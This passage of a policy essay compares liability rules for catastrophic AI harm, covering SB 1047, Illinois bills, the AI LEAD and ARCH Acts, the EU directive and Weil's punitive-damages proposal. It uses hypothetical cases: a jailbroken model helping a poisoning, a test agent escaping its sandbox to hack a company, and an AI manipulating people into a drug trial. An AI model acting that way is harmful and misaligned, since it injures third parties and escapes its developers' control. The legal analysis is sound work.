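In 2024, California came close to enacting a single duty of care that covered both misuse and loss of control. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to stop their models from causing or "materially enabling" critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from crimes a model committed with limited supervision.

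Under SB 1047, a court would have considered how good the developer's safety plan was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, this mostly clarified existing tort law, which already requires everyone to take reasonable care.

The state's Attorney General could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of compute, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million. The duty of care concerned disasters, but a penalty required only that a violation harm a person or property, or pose an imminent threat to public safety. In the toxin case, three deaths would have been enough for a penalty if they resulted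 from a careless release that also risked mass casualties.

The intrusion case would have been harder to bring, because the duties the bill imposed before a developer used a model did not apply if the use was only for training or "reasonable evaluation". The state could have argued that a hacking test in an insecure sandbox was not reasonable. It could also have relied on duties that began before training, including the duty to implement the safety plan as written.

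Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the laws that followed in California, New York and Illinois contain no such general duty. They rely mainly on civil penalties for failing to publish, report or keep promises. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* allows only the Attorney General to sue, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The money goes to a state fund rather than to victims.

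The Illinois law gives victims no new right to sue, but it doesn't change their existing rights. People harmed by a misused model and people harmed by one that acted on its own could both still sue for negligence, and a developer's failure to follow its own published framework would probably help them prove carelessness.

### Stricter liability or a safe harbour

Three later bills differ sharply on how much liability a developer should bear. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), or AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill that states could adopt. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, would exempt developers from liability under certain conditions, known as a safe harbour.

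| | AI LEAD Act | ARCH Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer is liable | It was careless, or its product was defective and unreasonably dangerous | Always, if a frontier model caused the harm | For intent or recklessness, or under ordinary law if it did not meet the safe harbour's conditions |
| Harm to which the rule applies | No minimum | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
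| Who can sue | Victims, and federal and state attorneys general | Victims and the state attorney general | The bill creates no new right for victims |

The AI LEAD Act is the only one of the three that would help the families in the toxin case. It covers products that are dangerous when misused in reasonably foreseeable ways, and a jailbreak is foreseeable. To claim defective design, the families would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk, such as a better filter that a rival already used. The software company would have a weaker claim, because liability under the bill depends on a product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, and the developer never sold the test agent.

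The ARCH Act is clearer about autonomous systems. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. One stated purpose is to spare victims from proving "absence of human control", which suggests that the Future of Life Institute meant the rule to cover misuse as well. But three deaths or a $10 million repair bill would fall far below the act's threshold. The institute's companion *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

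SB 3444 also treats the two risks alike, but in the developer's favour. A developer that published a safety plan and a transparency report, and followed the plan, would not be liable for a critical harm it caused through ordinary carelessness. Because this protection applies only to critical harms, a careless developer could face full liability for 99 serious injuries and none for 100. The conditions refer to a model's release, so it is unclear how a court would apply them to a test agent that the developer never released.

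OpenAI supported the safe harbour, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The state Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). On June 2, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in which it opposed "blanket safe harbors". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticises the blueprint for leaving out the standard of care, who could sue, and whether complying with the federal rules would excuse a developer from liability or only count in its favour.

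### The EU's rules for defective software

The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI model would not have to prove that its developer was careless. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, a date fixed by a correction published in May 2026.

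A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In the toxin case, the families would argue that people are entitled to expect that a little clever wording will not get a model to help with a poisoning. A court would have to consider "reasonably foreseeable use", and the directive's articles do not settle whether this includes a deliberate crime. If the court found a defect that contributed to the deaths, the man's crime would not reduce what the developer owed. In a US negligence case, the crime might free the developer from liability entirely.

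The directive also makes proof easier. If the developer refuses a valid order to disclose evidence, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the families need to show only that a defect, or its link to the deaths, is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence that might apply to a completely new kind of jailbreak.

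The software company would get nothing under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes or the loss of professional data. The developer of an unreleased model could also argue that it had never placed the model on the market or put it into service. The EU therefore has strict liability for many injuries from released products, but not for an escaped agent's attack on a business.

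A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the company. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 to make it easier for victims, including businesses, to sue over a developer's or user's fault. Courts could have presumed a causal link, subject to rebuttal, and ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. A parliamentary committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025, and the Commission formally withdrew it that October (*Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). The company would have to rely on the ordinary fault rules of whichever European country's law applied.

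### Punitive damages for near misses

Neither negligence nor strict liability does much about the worst outcomes. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. He proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages on top of compensation when a system does limited harm but could easily have done far more.

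Suppose the break-in at the software company did $10 million in harm but carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The developer would owe the $10 million and a further

$1,000,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = $100 million.

If 10,000 such near misses occur for every catastrophe, extra awards of $100 million each would add up to the catastrophe's full cost of $1 trillion, and a large developer could afford each award. If only 10 occur, each award would have to be $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Weil acknowledges this limit and suggests that governments might need to approve models before release if near misses turn out to be rare.

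The proposal suits loss of control especially well, because a model that oversteps in a small way may reveal a tendency that could do much more damage in another setting. Weil's example is an AI system that manipulates people into joining a dangerous drug trial because it can't recruit enough of them honestly. Misuse can also come close to a much larger disaster. The jailbreak in the toxin case led to three deaths, but a more skilled user might have used it to kill thousands.

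In either case a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. If it put the chance at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the extra award would fall from $100 million to $10 million. Nobody can currently measure the risk from an escaped agent that precisely, and the two sides' experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten.

Existing American law is another obstacle. California generally allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and a developer whose agent escapes may be guilty of none of these. The U.S. Supreme Court has also indicated that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation will be constitutional. The award in this example is ten times the compensation, though courts can consider the harm that might have resulted.

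The proposal could also encourage developers to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. A company might train its agents out of the behaviour that led to a lawsuit but leave the underlying tendency in place. Weil accepted this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would give heavy weight to the link between the two harms, so that awards are larger when preventing the smaller harm would also help prevent the catastrophe. That would favour better containment over narrow fixes. But a company facing a $100 million award would still have good reason to disclose less about a break-in than OpenAI did in July.

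### Bankruptcy, insurance and open weights

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. If a developer worth $5 billion causes $500 billion in harm, its owners lose at most 1% of that amount, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them little reason to prevent the rest. This limit applies equally to misuse and loss of control.

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer, because it provides money for victims and gives the insurer a reason to check the developer's precautions. Weil's plan includes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) description of a February 2026 talk. But Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that does not expect to pay for harm has little to insure against.

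Insurers may not want to cover AI liability because they have few past losses from which to set a price, and a single flaw in a popular model could bring claims from thousands of victims at once. Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped plant operators' liability. Weil rejects a cap for AI, arguing that a cap can make sense when the main aim is to compensate victims but removes the reason to prevent harm above the limit.

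Lawmakers have other ways to find someone who can pay. If a developer is insolvent, the AI LEAD Act would let victims recover from the business that deployed the model. That would help someone hurt by a hospital's AI system, but neither hypothetical case has a separate deployer. The EU's directive lets governments use compensation schemes, preferably not funded with public money, when nobody liable can pay.

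Developers of open-weight models also object that they lose control once people download the weights. The ARCH Act would still make frontier developers liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from open weights for five years after release. The EU's directive exempts free and open-source software only if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, so a company that gives a model away as part of its business may still be liable.

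It seems fair to make developers consider the risks before a release they can't undo. But five years is a long time to be responsible for other people's modifications, especially if another company's newer model could have given the same help. This objection is strongest for misuse. Whoever is running a downloaded agent when it goes wrong chose its tools and permissions, so that person may be a better target for a lawsuit than the developer.

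### Whether to have one liability rule

A single liability rule for both cases saves victims from proving what went on inside a model or who directed it. If developers were strictly liable only when a model acted on its own, they would have a reason to argue that a user had asked for the harm. In the earlier example of an agent that hacks a competitor to find out its prices, the developer would call the hack misuse, the customer would call it loss of control, and the competitor would wait for compensation while the other two argued.

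That difficulty is less serious for liability than for incident reports. A developer may have only days to file a report, but a court has months or years and can order both sides to produce the agent's records. Two rules are therefore workable, although they would make lawsuits longer and more expensive.

Applying either existing standard to both risks would have drawbacks. Under a negligence rule like SB 1047's, the software company would have to prove carelessness from evidence that the developer mostly controls. Full strict liability would make developers pay for crimes that the best available safeguards could not have stopped. Weil would accept that, because developers know most about the risks and can decide not to release a model. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) answers objections from Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who worries that state liability rules would stifle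 innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

A better division might depend on who controls the system. Whoever ran an agent would be strictly liable if it broke into a stranger's computers, so the developer would pay in the intrusion case without anyone having to examine intent. The developer of a released model that someone misused would be liable if the model's safeguards were worse than people could reasonably expect, and would have to produce the evidence that they were good enough. In the pricing case, the customer would pay the competitor first and could then recover from the developer if the model was defective. This would be hard on a small business that had no way of knowing its agent would hack anyone, so the developer should also be liable if the customer could not pay.

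People also disagree about how large a role liability should play. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024) replies to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Khan notes that compensating victims of a biological attack or a loss of control does not undo the harm, which is a reason to keep other triggers that apply before harm occurs.

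Whichever rule a legislature chooses, it should cover harms much smaller than a catastrophe. The ARCH Act's strict liability for property damage begins above $1 billion, where smaller developers may already be unable to pay. A lawsuit over a $10 million break-in works much better, because the victim can collect damages and the developer is still in business to fix what went wrong.
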